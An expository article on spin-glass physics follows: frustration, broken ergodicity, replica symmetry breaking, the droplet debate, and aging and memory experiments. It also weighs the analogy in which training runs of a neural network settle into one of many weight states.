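# Ergodicity breaking in spin glasses as a model for how trained neural networks settle into one of many states

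## Spin glasses, network training and the proposed comparison

A spin glass is a magnetic material whose atomic magnets freeze in an irregular pattern of directions when it is cooled. The usual examples are alloys, such as copper with a little iron or manganese scattered through it at random. Physicists have studied these materials closely since the 1970s, and the theory they built has proved useful in fields far from magnetism. Giorgio Parisi shared the 2021 physics prize for his part in that theory, and *Nobel Prize* (Schirber, 2021) lists protein shapes, financial markets and machine-learning algorithms among its applications.

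One such application compares training a neural network to cooling a spin glass. A cold spin glass stays in one of many possible states, depending on its history. Similarly, training runs that differ only by chance can end with different weights and different behaviour. Some researchers suspect that the two processes have more in common than this resemblance.

### Spins, couplings and heat

A spin is the small magnetic moment of a single atom. The simplest models let it point only up or down and write it as a number, $s_i = +1$ or $s_i = -1$. A list of values for all the spins is a configuration. Two spins $i$ and $j$ may have a coupling $J_{ij}$, a number for how strongly they affect each other and in which sense. In the model of Edwards and Anderson, from which Mézard (2023), in *Spin glass theory and its new challenge*, starts, the energy of a configuration is

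$$E(s) = -\sum_{(ij)} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j ,$$

where the sum runs over neighbouring pairs. If a coupling is positive, the pair has lower energy when its spins agree; if it is negative, when they disagree. With all couplings positive there is no puzzle: every spin points the same way, and the material is an ordinary magnet like iron.

Heat keeps the spins flipping. Given long enough, a system at temperature $T$ (in units of energy) takes up configuration $s$ with probability proportional to $e^{-E(s)/T}$, which is called the Boltzmann distribution. At high temperature all configurations are about equally likely, and as $T$ falls the probability concentrates on those with the lowest energy. A cold spin glass, however, may never reach this distribution.

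### Frustration and quenched disorder

Negative couplings can make it impossible for every pair of spins to have its lowest energy at once. For example, if three spins are each coupled to the other two with $J = -1$, each pair has its lowest energy when its two spins are opposed. The total energy is $E = s_1 s_2 + s_2 s_3 + s_1 s_3$. If spin 1 is up and spin 2 is down, that pair has its lowest energy, but spin 3 has to match one of them, so one of the other pairs does not. The eight configurations are as follows.

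| Configurations | Pairs that agree | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| ↑↑↑, ↓↓↓ | 3 | +3 |
| ↑↑↓, ↑↓↑, ↓↑↑, ↓↓↑, ↓↑↓, ↑↓↓ | 1 | −1 |

Six configurations tie for the lowest energy, and none of them satisfies all three couplings. Physicists call this conflict frustration. Cooling does not resolve it. The combined probability of the two configurations with all spins alike falls from about 11 per cent at $T = 4$ to about 0.6 per cent at $T = 1$, but the other six remain equally likely however cold the triangle gets.

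The triangle is still not a glass, because it can move among all six of its lowest-energy arrangements by flipping one spin at a time, without changing its energy. One flip turns up-up-down into up-down-down, and another gives up-down-up. Frustration has produced many equally good arrangements, but nothing holds the system in any of them. A regular lattice of such triangles is not a glass either. Sherrington points out in *Spin Glasses* that this lattice does not order at any temperature, and says that spin-glass behaviour seems to also need quenched disorder, which is randomness that enters when the system forms and stays constant from then on.

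In the alloys, this randomness comes from the positions of the magnetic atoms. The coupling between two atoms alternates between positive and negative as the distance between them grows, so random positions produce a random mixture of signs. The atoms stay fixed while their spins turn. Theorists usually leave out the atoms and draw the couplings directly from a probability distribution. In the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, for example, every spin interacts with every other, and each of the $N(N-1)/2$ couplings is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $1/N$.

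Chance therefore enters twice, and Mézard distinguishes the two. A random draw first fixes the couplings, which define a particular piece of material, called a sample. Heat then randomly changes the spins within that sample. Some properties, such as the energy per spin, are the same for almost every large sample, while others, such as the lowest-energy configuration, vary from sample to sample. Finding out whether a sample can settle into more than one state requires holding its couplings fixed and comparing copies of it.

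### Weights, loss and runs

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers in it, its weights. It consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by weights, adds them up and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. Training sets the weights from examples. Given $P$ examples, each with an input $\xi^\mu$ and a right answer $y^\mu$, engineers measure the network's errors by a loss, such as

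$$L(W) = \sum_{\mu=1}^{P} \left( y^\mu - f(W, \xi^\mu) \right)^2 ,$$

where $W$ stands for all the weights together and $f(W,\xi)$ for the network's output. The loss as a function of all the weights is the loss landscape. Low ground in it means a good fit to the examples.

The standard way down is stochastic gradient descent. It begins from random weights. At each step the procedure picks a small batch $B$ of examples, computes the gradient of the loss on that batch (the direction in which this loss rises fastest) and moves the weights a little the opposite way:

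$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\, \nabla L_B(W) .$$

The number $\eta$ is the learning rate. The method is called "stochastic" because each batch is only part of the data, so its gradient is a noisy version of the gradient of the full loss.

Several things in this procedure depend on chance. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) distinguishes the starting weights, the order of the examples, and the random changes that engineers often make to each example to stretch a dataset. A seed is a number from which the computer generates such choices, so reusing a seed repeats them. The contributions do not simply add up. Over 4,000 runs of 64 passes through the data, varying only the starting weights gave a standard deviation of 0.158 percentage points in accuracy on unseen examples, while varying all three gave 0.160.

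Training with every seed fixed produces the same network each time if the hardware repeats its arithmetic exactly, but graphics processors often do not. In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021), the weights of otherwise identical runs on such processors diverged within 100 steps. The discrepancy in a single operation is tiny, at 0.003 per cent in one test reported in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021). Engineers using the software library in that test can switch the effect off, which reduces speed by around 15 per cent, but no seed controls it. Two runs with the same seed can therefore end with different weights. A run is one complete execution of training, including accidents of hardware. The protocol is everything the engineers choose and do not leave to chance, such as the data, their planned order and the learning-rate schedule.

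### Weights as spins

Elizabeth Gardner pioneered the use of statistical physics in the space of weights, with the perceptron, a network that has no hidden layers between input and output. The idea is to give each set of weights a probability

$$P(W) \propto P_0(W)\, e^{-\beta L(W)} ,$$

where $P_0$ describes which weights are plausible before any data come in and $\beta$ acts as an inverse temperature. Apart from $P_0$ this is the Boltzmann distribution with the loss in place of the energy. Baity-Jesi and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing Dynamics*, extended the comparison from the landscape to the process of training, with a counterpart for most of the items below.

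| Spin glass | Network training | Where the match could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Spins | Weights | Spins in the basic models have two values; weights vary continuously |
| Energy | Training loss | A frustrated magnet cannot satisfy every coupling; a large network may fit every example |
| Quenched disorder | Training data | Model couplings are independent random numbers; real data have structure |
| Heat | Noise in the gradient | Heat acts evenly; gradient noise does not |
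| Quench (sudden cooling from a random, hot start) | Training from random weights | Some training starts from weights that already encode a great deal |
| Copies of one sample | Runs on the same data | Different weights can compute the same function |

Every row is an assumption to be tested, and any of them could fail while the others hold.

The most ambitious attempt to derive the match came from Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2015), in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*. They considered networks whose neurons output either zero or their summed input. The output of such a network is a sum over all the paths from input to output, and each active path contributes its input multiplied by the $H$ weights along it, where $H$ is the number of layers of weights. Now suppose that the inputs on different paths are independent random numbers, that every path is equally likely to be active,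 that a smaller set of distinct weights recurs evenly throughout the network, and that the sum of the squared weights is constant. The loss then has the form

$$L(w) \propto \sum_{i_1, \ldots, i_H} X_{i_1 \ldots i_H}\, w_{i_1} w_{i_2} \cdots w_{i_H} .$$

Random numbers $X$ replace the couplings, and products of $H$ weights replace products of two spins. Physicists had already studied this model, the spherical spin glass, so its mathematics was ready to use. But the comparison relies on several assumptions, including that the terms are independent. In a real network they are far from independent because one input feeds a great many paths, and Choromanska and colleagues themselves called the assumptions possibly unrealistic. More than a decade later, Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, still list independence and redundancy of the weights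 as unverified for practical networks.

Frustration is a more basic worry. It was half of what made a spin glass, and it means that no configuration can satisfy all the couplings at once. Many modern networks are overparameterized: they have more weights than they need to fit their training data exactly. For such a network there are weights that satisfy every example together, so the conflict that drives the physics may be absent. (A network too small for its data is closer to the magnet in this respect.)

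Training data also don't much resemble random couplings. Mézard notes that images in the standard collection of handwritten digits have 784 pixels each, but the distances between neighbouring images suggest that they vary in only about 15 independent directions. Physicists developed spin-glass theory for disorder without such structure. Mézard also doubts that the loss landscapes of deep networks are as rough as the energy landscapes of spin glasses, because plain gradient descent works so well on them.

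Huang and Deng give the usual estimate that the effective temperature of training is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size, so engineers can speak, within limits, of hotter and colder training. But a heat bath agitates all the spins equally, whatever state the system is in, whereas gradient noise changes as the weights move and tends to be strongest in the directions where the loss curves most steeply. Such noise need not lead to a Boltzmann distribution. It can even vanish, which thermal noise in a magnet at a fixed temperature above zero never does. When a network fits every example exactly and the loss is the squared error above with no added terms, the gradient of every batch is zero and the weights stop moving, whatever the learning rate.

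The quench is perhaps the closest match in the comparison. The spins of a very hot magnet are random and unrelated to its couplings, just as a network's random starting weights are unrelated to its training data. The match is weaker for fine-tuning, which starts from the weights of an earlier run. A schedule that gradually lowers the learning rate is also more like slow cooling than a quench.

Two training runs can produce very different weights without learning different functions, because of the symmetries in the last row of the table. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their weights, changes the list of weights but not the function the network computes. A network has an enormous number of these symmetries, while a magnet with no outside field has one comparable symmetry, the reversal of all its spins at once.

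### Neurons as spins

Much of what physicists have written about spin glasses and neural networks concerns another mapping altogether. In it the neurons are the spins, +1 when active and −1 when silent, and the weights are the couplings, which stay fixed while the neurons change. The classic case is the Hopfield network, a model of memory. To store patterns $\xi^1, \ldots, \xi^p$ in $N$ neurons, one sets the coupling between each pair to

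$$J_{ij} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{\mu=1}^{p} \xi_i^\mu \xi_j^\mu .$$

If there are few enough patterns, each becomes a valley in the energy, and a network that starts from a corrupted copy of a pattern returns to the original.

Recent authors have applied this mapping to ordinary trained networks. Barney, Winer and Galitski (2024), in *Neural Networks as Spin Models*, proved that a network with random, untrained weights corresponds to a layered version of the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick spin glass. They then trained networks on handwritten digits and found that training soon replaced the glass phase with a more ordered one, which survived to higher temperatures the longer training went on. Li (2025), in *A Spin Glass Characterization of Neural Networks*, built a Hopfield-type network from a given network's neurons and weights, sampled 1,000 spin configurations at each temperature, and used their overlap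 (the average product of matching spins) as a fingerprint of the original network.

These results treat the neurons of a single network as spins. A configuration is a pattern of activity among the neurons, and the temperature is a simulation setting unrelated to gradient noise. If the weights are the spins instead, a configuration is a whole network, and training is the motion between configurations. Barney and colleagues' finding that training destroys a glass is therefore not evidence against glassy training, because their glass consists of neurons. From here on, the comparison treats weights as spins, because what reruns of training can reach is a question about weights.

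Two recent results lend that comparison some support. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) made minute changes early in training and found that otherwise identical runs reliably diverged towards distinct minima of the loss. The effect faded quickly when the change came later. In *Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation–Dissipation Theorem Lead to Generalization*, Li and Goldenfeld (2026) showed that a simple linear model with more weights than examples keeps a permanent trace of its starting weights. They call this broken ergodicity, the physicists' term for confinement to one part of the space of configurations. Read alongside the physics of spin glasses, such findings invite the conclusion that training settles into one of many non-equivalent states, depending on the path it took, and that reruns therefore do not show all the behaviours the training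 could produce.

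## How a spin glass breaks ergodicity

A system is ergodic if its average over a long enough time equals its average over all the configurations open to it. Take any quantity $f$ that depends on the configuration, such as the energy or the direction of one spin. The time average follows a single system from a starting configuration $x_0$ through its later configurations $x_1, x_2, \ldots$:

$$f^*(x_0) = \lim_{k \to \infty} \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} f(x_i) .$$

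The ensemble average ignores the motion and weights each configuration by its probability. For a magnet at temperature $T$ this is the Boltzmann probability, so

$$\langle f \rangle = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{s} f(s)\, e^{-E(s)/T} , \qquad Z = \sum_s e^{-E(s)/T} .$$

*The Ergodic Hierarchy*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines a system as ergodic when the two averages agree for every such quantity and almost every starting point. The share of time an ergodic system spends in each region therefore equals that region's probability, so the system cannot get permanently stuck in one part of the space.

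Suppose a cold magnet has two equally probable states, one with an average spin of +0.9 and the other with −0.9. The ensemble average is zero. But if the magnet stays in one state for the whole of a measurement, the experimenter records +0.9 or −0.9, not zero. Ergodicity is then broken on the timescale of that measurement.

No finite magnet above absolute zero breaks ergodicity in the strict sense. Heat can flip any spin, so given unlimited time the magnet passes through every configuration. In practice, whether a magnet counts as non-ergodic depends on how long this takes.

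### Escape times and components

To leave a state, a system usually has to climb an energy barrier. If the barrier has height $B$, the typical time to escape is

$$t = t_0\, e^{B/T} ,$$

where $t_0$ is the time between attempts, about $10^{-12}$ seconds for an atomic spin. When the barrier is 25 times the temperature, the exponential is about $7 \times 10^{10}$ and the escape takes about 0.07 seconds. When the ratio is 50, it takes about 160 years. Halving the temperature is enough to get from one to the other. In the example above, an hour's measurement at the higher temperature would cover some 50,000 escapes and give an average near zero, while an hour at the lower temperature would almost certainly show only one state.

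*Broken ergodicity* (Palmer, 1982) gives the standard account of this situation. A system that is not ergodic on the timescale of an experiment stays in one part of its configuration space, which Palmer calls a component. Theorists should therefore compute thermal averages within one component at a time, and use a second set of probabilities for how often each component occurs. Palmer calls this a two-level statistical mechanics. In the example, the lower level gives averages of +0.9 and −0.9, and the upper level gives each an even chance. Averaging over both components at once gives zero, which nobody will measure. If the comparison with training holds, repeated training runs are samples from the upper-level distribution.

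Components depend on the observation time. Turning the escape law round gives the highest barrier that a system is likely to cross in time $t$:

$$B = T \ln (t/t_0) .$$

This is about $28\,T$ for one second, $36\,T$ for an hour, $45\,T$ for a year and $68\,T$ for the age of the universe. The formula suggests a simple picture in which the system wanders repeatedly over a bounded region, which grows very slowly as the system has time to cross higher barriers.

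Much of that picture comes from drawing landscapes as one-dimensional curves. In *A New Look at Broken Ergodicity*, Stein and Newman (1994) studied random walks on random surfaces in one dimension and in many. They confirmed several parts of the standard account, but found that others hold in one dimension and need changing in higher ones. The parts that need changing include the claims that confining barriers grow logarithmically with time, that components must be bounded regions that depend on the observation time, and that the system keeps returning to regions it has already visited.

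The reason is easy to see. On a line, a walker has to cross every peak in its way. As it meets higher ones it tends to turn back and retrace its path, and *Anomalous dimensionality dependence of diffusion in a rugged energy landscape* (2016) describes how this can stop diffusion almost entirely. With more dimensions there are ways round. A magnet of $N$ spins has $N$ directions in which to move at every step, and a network has as many as it has weights, so a high peak between two configurations is poor evidence that the system cannot get from one to the other. (Stein and Newman's models are walkers, not magnets, and do not show which routes a spin glass actually has.)

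### Barriers that grow with the sample

A state with an escape time of 160 years may be only metastable, even though it looks permanent in a laboratory. Newman and Stein (2007), in *The Effect of Pure State Structure on Nonequilibrium Dynamics*, distinguish metastable states from pure states by how the barriers around them change with sample size. As the sample gets larger, the barriers around a metastable state stay roughly the same height, while those around a pure state grow without limit.

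If the ratio of barrier to temperature is 50 at every size, the escape takes 160 years whether the sample has a thousand spins or a billion. If the ratio is instead proportional to the sample's width and equals 25 at ten atoms, it is 50 at twenty atoms and 250 at a hundred, which gives an escape time of more than $10^{96}$ seconds. In an infinite sample, the escape then never happens, and ergodicity breaks in the strict sense. Ordinary magnets have barriers that grow with width. In *Equilibrium Pure States and Nonequilibrium Chaos*, Newman and Stein note that the time a finite ferromagnet (a magnet like iron, whose spins line up) takes to flip between its two states grows exponentially with its width.

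An experimenter with one sample cannot tell the two cases apart, because the sample stays where it is in both. From here on, "state" alone means a pure state.

### States that no symmetry connects

A ferromagnet has two states, and reversing every spin turns one into the other without changing the energy. Anything true of one state therefore holds for the other with the signs reversed. It is also easy to choose between them with a weak field, since cooling the magnet in an upward field produces the state that points up.

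A spin glass with no outside field has the same reversal symmetry, so its states come in mirror pairs. If there is more than one pair, no symmetry connects one pair to another. Each pair has its own irregular pattern, which depends on the random couplings. A field that favoured one of these patterns would have to point up at some atoms and down at others, in an arrangement that nobody knows beforehand. *Probability Theory in Statistical Physics, Percolation, and Other Random Topics* (2020) therefore leaves open whether experimenters can easily prepare a spin glass in a single pure state, even when they keep it as near to equilibrium as current technology allows.

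### Overlaps in the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model

Without a field to pick out states, physicists tell them apart by comparing copies of one sample. For two configurations $\sigma$ and $\tau$ with the same couplings, the overlap is

$$q = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sigma_i \tau_i .$$

Identical configurations have an overlap of 1, mirror images have −1, and configurations that agree on half their spins have 0. Two configurations of 1,000 spins that differ in 100 places have an overlap of 0.8. According to the review *Spin Glasses* (2025), two copies of a spin glass need not be alike, even if each has reached equilibrium separately under the same conditions. The overlap of two states is calculated from each spin's average value $m_i$ within each state. A state's overlap with itself, written $q_{\mathrm{EA}}$, is less than 1 because heat keeps some of the spins flipping.

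Physicists first worked these overlaps out for the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model. It is a mean-field model: no spin has special neighbours, so each responds only to the collective effect of the rest. Such models are usually soluble, but this one took several years. The task was to average $\log Z$ over the random couplings, which gives the free energy $F = -T \log Z$ (the energy minus the temperature times the entropy). Averaging a logarithm directly is hard, so Sherrington and Kirkpatrick used the identity

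$$\log Z = \lim_{n \to 0} \frac{Z^n - 1}{n} .$$

When $n$ is a whole number, $Z^n$ describes $n$ copies of the same sample, called replicas. Averaging over the couplings gives a formula in terms of the overlaps between the replicas. One then lets $n$ go to zero, although it is unclear what it means for the number of replicas to approach zero.

Sherrington and Kirkpatrick assumed that every pair of replicas has the same overlap, which seemed safe because replicas are identical by construction. This assumption led to an entropy of −0.16 per spin at absolute zero, which is impossible for spins with two values because their entropy is the logarithm of a number of configurations. Charbonneau (2022) recounts in *From the replica trick to the replica symmetry breaking technique* that David Thouless, who refereed Sherrington and Kirkpatrick's paper, would accept the word "solvable" for the model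 but not "exactly solvable". Thouless and a student, Jairo de Almeida, later showed that the assumption of equal overlaps caused the error.

In *Nobel Lecture*, Parisi (2023) describes how he resolved the problem of negative entropy. He sorted the replicas into groups, with one overlap within groups and another between them, and the entropy rose to −0.01. Subdividing the groups endlessly brought it to zero. This method, called replica symmetry breaking, gave good numerical results, but at first not even Parisi knew what it meant physically.

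The meaning came a few years later. A cold sample has many equilibrium states, and each state $\alpha$ has a probability $w_\alpha$. Draw two copies of the sample independently from the Boltzmann distribution. The distribution of their overlap is

$$P_J(q) = \sum_{(\alpha, \gamma)\,:\; q_{\alpha\gamma} = q} w_\alpha w_\gamma ,$$

where $J$ marks the fixed couplings and the sum runs over all pairs of states whose overlap is $q$ (a state also pairs with itself). On a graph, each overlap that occurs is a spike. For the two-state magnet above, half of the pairs have an overlap of $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$ and half have −0.81, so there are two spikes, one for each sign. In the cold Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model there are many more, and their average over samples covers a whole interval of overlaps. Their positions and heights also vary between samples, however large the samples are. Parisi (2008),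 in *The physical Meaning of Replica Symmetry Breaking*, shows four simulated three-dimensional samples of $16^3$ spins, produced in the same way except for the random draw of couplings, whose overlap distributions look quite different from one another.

The states also have a tree-like arrangement. For any three of them,

$$q_{\alpha\gamma} \geq \min(q_{\alpha\beta},\, q_{\beta\gamma}) ,$$

a property called ultrametricity. If states A and B have an overlap of 0.7, and B and C have 0.3, then A and C must have exactly 0.3. One can therefore place the states at the tips of a tree, where the distance between two tips depends on how far down one must go to find a common branch. It is tempting to read the tree as a record of choices made during cooling. Parisi stresses that it is a property of the equilibrium states and has nothing to do with evolution in time, although the same lecture compares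 it with biological classification, where the tree does reflect history.

Parisi also distinguishes two kinds of glass by how their states are arranged. If one division into groups is enough to describe the states, they are placed almost at random, at a fixed distance from one another, with very high barriers between them. If the groups keep dividing without end, as in the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, every state has others arbitrarily close to it and the barriers are much lower.

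Proofs have since replaced most of the guesswork about this model. Francesco Guerra and Michel Talagrand proved Parisi's formula for the free energy, and Dmitry Panchenko proved that the states have the tree-like arrangement. Nobody has yet made the original calculation, which takes the number of replicas to zero, rigorous.

### In what sense the states differ

The theory predicts that the many states of a spin glass behave much alike. The usual assumption, which Parisi calls "phase democracy", is that bulk quantities such as the energy per spin have the same value in every state, apart from corrections proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$. For a million spins, these corrections are about one part in a thousand. The free energies are even closer. A state's probability is proportional to $e^{-F_\alpha/T}$, so if one state is twice as probable as another, their free energies differ by only $0.69\,T$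 for the entire sample.

Parisi gives the example of a long chain molecule that can fold in many ways. Two very different folds may have nearly the same density, and we can tell them apart only by comparing them directly. Likewise, two copies of a spin glass can have the same energy and the same magnetization (roughly zero) but differ in half their spins.

Sherrington, in *Landscape Paradigms in Physics and Biology*, uses "non-equivalent" for large-scale states that result from different starting configurations and that the system does not pass between on realistic timescales. Non-equivalent states in this sense have different patterns, and no symmetry turns one pattern into another, but they need not differ in any bulk property.

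The states differ in quantities that treat individual spins differently. One such quantity uses the pattern of one state as a template, with plus or minus one for each atom, and averages the product of each spin and its template value. This average is high in the state that supplied the template and can be close to zero in another, so it can distinguish two states that an energy measurement cannot.

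This qualification matters most when applying the physics to networks. Training loss corresponds to energy, so we would expect different runs to end with different weights but nearly equal loss. We cannot tell from spin-glass theory whether a network's behaviour on new inputs is more like a bulk quantity or more like the template average.

Phase democracy applies only to states that matter in equilibrium. Spin glasses have many other stationary states, most of which are metastable and have higher free energy, and a sample that cools quickly may well end up in one of them.

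### Why broken ergodicity is not replica symmetry breaking

Broken ergodicity is different from replica symmetry breaking, though writers on glassy systems often treat the terms as interchangeable. Broken ergodicity concerns whether a system can move from one region to another in the time available, whereas replica symmetry breaking concerns the Boltzmann distribution, in particular the overlaps between copies drawn from it. Ergodicity can break without replica symmetry breaking. A ferromagnet breaks it with a single mirror pair of states, and so does any system stuck behind a high but finite barrier, if it is observed for less time than it needs to cross.

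Absolute zero is a more striking case. Wang (2026), in *Chaos picture of spin glasses*, points out that the overlap distribution there is simple even though configuration space has broken into a great many separate regions. The reason is that overlaps count states by probability, and at absolute zero all the probability belongs to the lowest-energy pair. Wang therefore distinguishes the number of states from an effective number,

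$$N_{\mathrm{eff}} = \exp\Big( -\sum_\alpha p_\alpha \ln p_\alpha \Big) .$$

The effective number of states is 4 when four states are equally probable, but about 1.2 when one has probability 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. The three rare states are just as confining, so a system that starts in one of them will stay there, even though they barely affect the overlap distribution.

The converse can fail too, because an infinite system may have several states and still not stay in any of them. This follows from Newman and Stein's theorems about quenches, in which an infinite magnet with fixed couplings starts in a random configuration and changes through random thermal flips. Suppose that, whatever the start, the probability distribution over configurations settles into a single pure state, which may depend on the start but not on the flips. They proved that this pure state must then be the same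 for almost every start.

The proof compares two starting configurations that differ in finitely many spins. If the same random flips act on both, the two copies have some chance of becoming identical, so their eventual distributions overlap. Distinct pure states do not overlap, so both copies must reach the same one. Changing finitely many spins at the start therefore cannot affect which state is reached, and by Kolmogorov's zero–one law, a standard theorem of probability, that state cannot depend on the starting configuration at all.

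This conclusion cannot hold in a cold magnet with several possible states, because reversing every spin at the start should reverse the outcome. Therefore, if the system settles at all, almost every random start could lead to more than one state, depending on the flips that follow.

A spin glass may not settle into one state. A second theorem covers systems with a single mirror pair of states, or any countable number, and $q_{\mathrm{EA}}$ above zero. If every run settled, two runs from independent starts would sometimes have an overlap of $+q_{\mathrm{EA}}$ and sometimes $-q_{\mathrm{EA}}$. But in an infinite system whose disorder is statistically the same everywhere, the overlap must take one value with probability 1, so the runs do not settle. Domains of the different states form, and the walls between them keep sweeping across any finite region and changing its state, as happens in the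 two-dimensional ferromagnet. The only alternative is an uncountable number of states, with almost every pair having zero overlap.

Newman and Stein expect a moving wall to cross a region in a time that grows as some power of the region's width, whereas a spontaneous flip, which requires climbing a barrier, takes an exponentially long time. If a region spends equal time in each state, its time average can equal the ensemble average despite the infinite barriers. The two averages can differ if, at any given moment, the region has spent more of its past in one state than in the other. The theorems are about infinite systems, and a real sample can certainly get stuck, but they show that one cannot infer confinement just by counting states.

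### Whether real spin glasses have many states

Parisi's theory has been proved for a model in which the distance between spins plays no role. In a real alloy, nearby spins interact most strongly, and theorists usually represent this with the Edwards–Anderson model on a cubic lattice. They have disputed for about forty years whether that model has many equilibrium states in three dimensions. The dispute does not directly affect the loss model of Choromanska and colleagues, which is a mean-field model. But it means that the real magnets that give the comparison its name have not been shown to have many equilibrium states.

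Supporters of replica symmetry breaking think that the mean-field theory is qualitatively right in three dimensions. The rival droplet picture allows only one mirror pair of states, as in a ferromagnet. Its basic excitation is a droplet, a connected group of spins that flip together. The free energy needed to flip a droplet grows with its size, so very large rearrangements take too much free energy to contribute to equilibrium. Two other positions fall between these. *On the true low-energy excitations of the three-dimensional spin glass* (Chilin, Marinari and colleagues, 2026) classifies all four by how much energy a rearrangement that takes the overlap to zero requires, and by whether the interface around the flipped spins fills space.

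| | Interface fills space | Interface does not fill space |
|---|---|---|
| Cost stays about the same in larger samples | Replica symmetry breaking | "Trivial–non-trivial" picture |
| Cost grows with the sample | Chaotic pairs | Droplet picture |

Simulations mostly favour many states. Chilin, Parisi and colleagues brought lattices 16 spins wide to equilibrium at about a fifth of the critical temperature, where the glass forms, and got usable results at a width of 18. Overlaps near zero had a positive probability at the sizes they studied. They also estimated a dimension $d_f$ for the interfaces from how fast the number of links an interface crosses grows with the width of the lattice. A value of 3 means the interface fills space. Their values on small lattices were consistent with an earlier estimate of 2.58 but rose as the lattices grew, and they consider 3 the simplest interpretation.

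The weakness of this evidence is that the lattices are small. A lattice 18 spins wide has 5,832 spins, but the argument is about what happens as the number goes to infinity. If the estimate of $d_f$ changed between a width of 8 and a width of 18, it could presumably change again at larger widths. Some data have also supported the droplet picture. In samples with free surfaces, the probability of overlaps near zero seemed to fall with size at the rate the droplet picture predicts. Wang attributes this to surface effects, because the results for free and periodic boundaries converge at larger sizes.

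Wang thinks that both camps are partly right. In a spin glass, a slight change of temperature can alter which states are most probable. Large droplets could then take a lot of energy to form at a typical temperature, as the droplet picture requires, while samples near a changeover have two very different states with comparable probability. The average over many samples would then give a positive probability of overlaps near zero. This would also explain why a positive exponent for droplet energy does not show which camp is right, since even the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model has one. The argument is heuristic, and Wang concedes that there is no rigorous proof for finite dimensions.

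Mathematicians have proved related results but have not answered the question. *Positive-temperature spin-glass order on the three-dimensional Migdal-Kadanoff lattice* (2026) proves that spin-glass order exists above absolute zero on a hierarchical lattice used as a stand-in for three dimensions. At low temperature, two copies of a sample on this lattice have an average squared overlap close to 1. This is compatible with a single pair of states, and also with many states if one pair has nearly all the probability.

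Newman and Stein (2026), in *Absence of σ-criticality in Short-Range Spin Glasses*, studied the lowest-energy configurations of the Edwards–Anderson model. They proved that changing a single coupling cannot alter the stability of a positive fraction of all the couplings in an infinite sample. If it could, there would have to be more than one mirror pair of lowest-energy configurations, so the proof rules out one route to many ground states but leaves their number open. Even a definite answer would not end the dispute, because according to Wang a single pair at absolute zero is compatible with many states at higher temperatures.

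Experiments cannot settle the dispute either. Below the critical temperature, a laboratory spin glass never reaches any of the disputed equilibrium states, however long it sits undisturbed. Its condition depends on how it cooled and how long it has been cold. The largest correlated regions that experimenters have produced were about 200 atoms across, close to the critical temperature. At low temperatures, the regions are no wider than the lattices in the simulations. Chilin and colleagues argue that their results are therefore relevant to experiments, whatever is true of an infinite sample.

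## How history decides which state a spin glass reaches

The configuration a cold spin glass reaches depends on both chance and the cooling protocol. Chance plays a role because, even when an experimenter cools the same sample twice in the same way, the spins start from different hot configurations and heat flips them in a different order. The protocol includes the experimenter's choices, such as the cooling rate, a pause during cooling or a magnetic field. In Palmer's two-level scheme, the system ends up in a component at random according to a set of probabilities, and changing the protocol changes those probabilities.

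Laboratory measurements can detect almost none of the effect of chance on which state a spin glass reaches. A sample may contain $10^{22}$ magnetic atoms, and the largest correlated regions are about 200 atoms across, so it has at least $10^{15}$ regions that took on their patterns more or less independently. Their differences cancel in any measurement of the whole sample, and two coolings under the same protocol give practically the same magnetization curve. Detecting the effect of chance requires comparing two copies spin by spin, which is possible only in simulations and theory. In a model without a field, a run and the same run with every spin reversed are equally likely, so two independent runs on the same couplings have an average overlap of zero at every moment, however closely their energies agree.

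### Cooling in a field, and aging

The simplest test of how history affects a spin glass uses a weak magnetic field. An experimenter cools the sample below its glass temperature $T_g$ with no field, then switches the field on. The magnetization jumps, then rises slowly for as long as anyone measures it. If the field is already on during cooling, the magnetization comes out higher and hardly changes afterwards. The two magnetizations differ even though the final temperature and field are the same. Above $T_g$ the difference disappears.

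*Slow Dynamics and Aging in Spin Glasses* (Vincent, Hammann and colleagues, 1996) reports that any change of field sets off a very long relaxation, whose pace depends on how long the sample has been in the glass phase. To show this, experimenters cool a sample in a weak field, wait for a time $t_w$, switch the field off and record how the remaining magnetization decays. The slow part of the decay takes roughly hours after a one-hour wait and roughly days after a one-day wait. This dependence on waiting time is called aging. In equilibrium, the decay would not depend on when the measurement began, so a spin glass that ages is still out of equilibrium.

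### Memory and rejuvenation

In *Memory and Chaos Effects in Spin Glasses* (1998), Jonason, Vincent and colleagues showed that a sample's progress toward equilibrium depends on the temperatures at which it ages, not only on how long it stays cold. They took an insulating spin glass with $T_g$ at 16.7 kelvin and measured its susceptibility, which is its response to a weak oscillating field. The field oscillated once every 25 seconds, and the part of the response that lagged behind it fell noticeably as the sample aged.

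Experimenters first cooled a spin glass sample to 5 kelvin at 0.1 kelvin per minute and heated it at the same rate to get a reference curve. They then repeated the cooling but stopped at 12 kelvin for seven hours. During the stop the susceptibility fell, as expected in an aging sample. When cooling resumed, the susceptibility returned to the reference curve within a few kelvin, as if there had been no stop. This is called rejuvenation. Finally, they heated the sample without stopping. Near 12 kelvin the susceptibility dipped below the reference curve and retraced the earlier aging, which is called the memory effect.

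A sample can hold more than one such record. After one sample was held for seven hours at 12 kelvin and forty hours at 9 kelvin, both dips appeared on reheating. The two temperatures must be far enough apart, because a long stay just below the first stop slowly erases its dip. Heating the sample above the temperature of a stop also erases that stop's dip. A metallic alloy of copper and manganese gave similar results.

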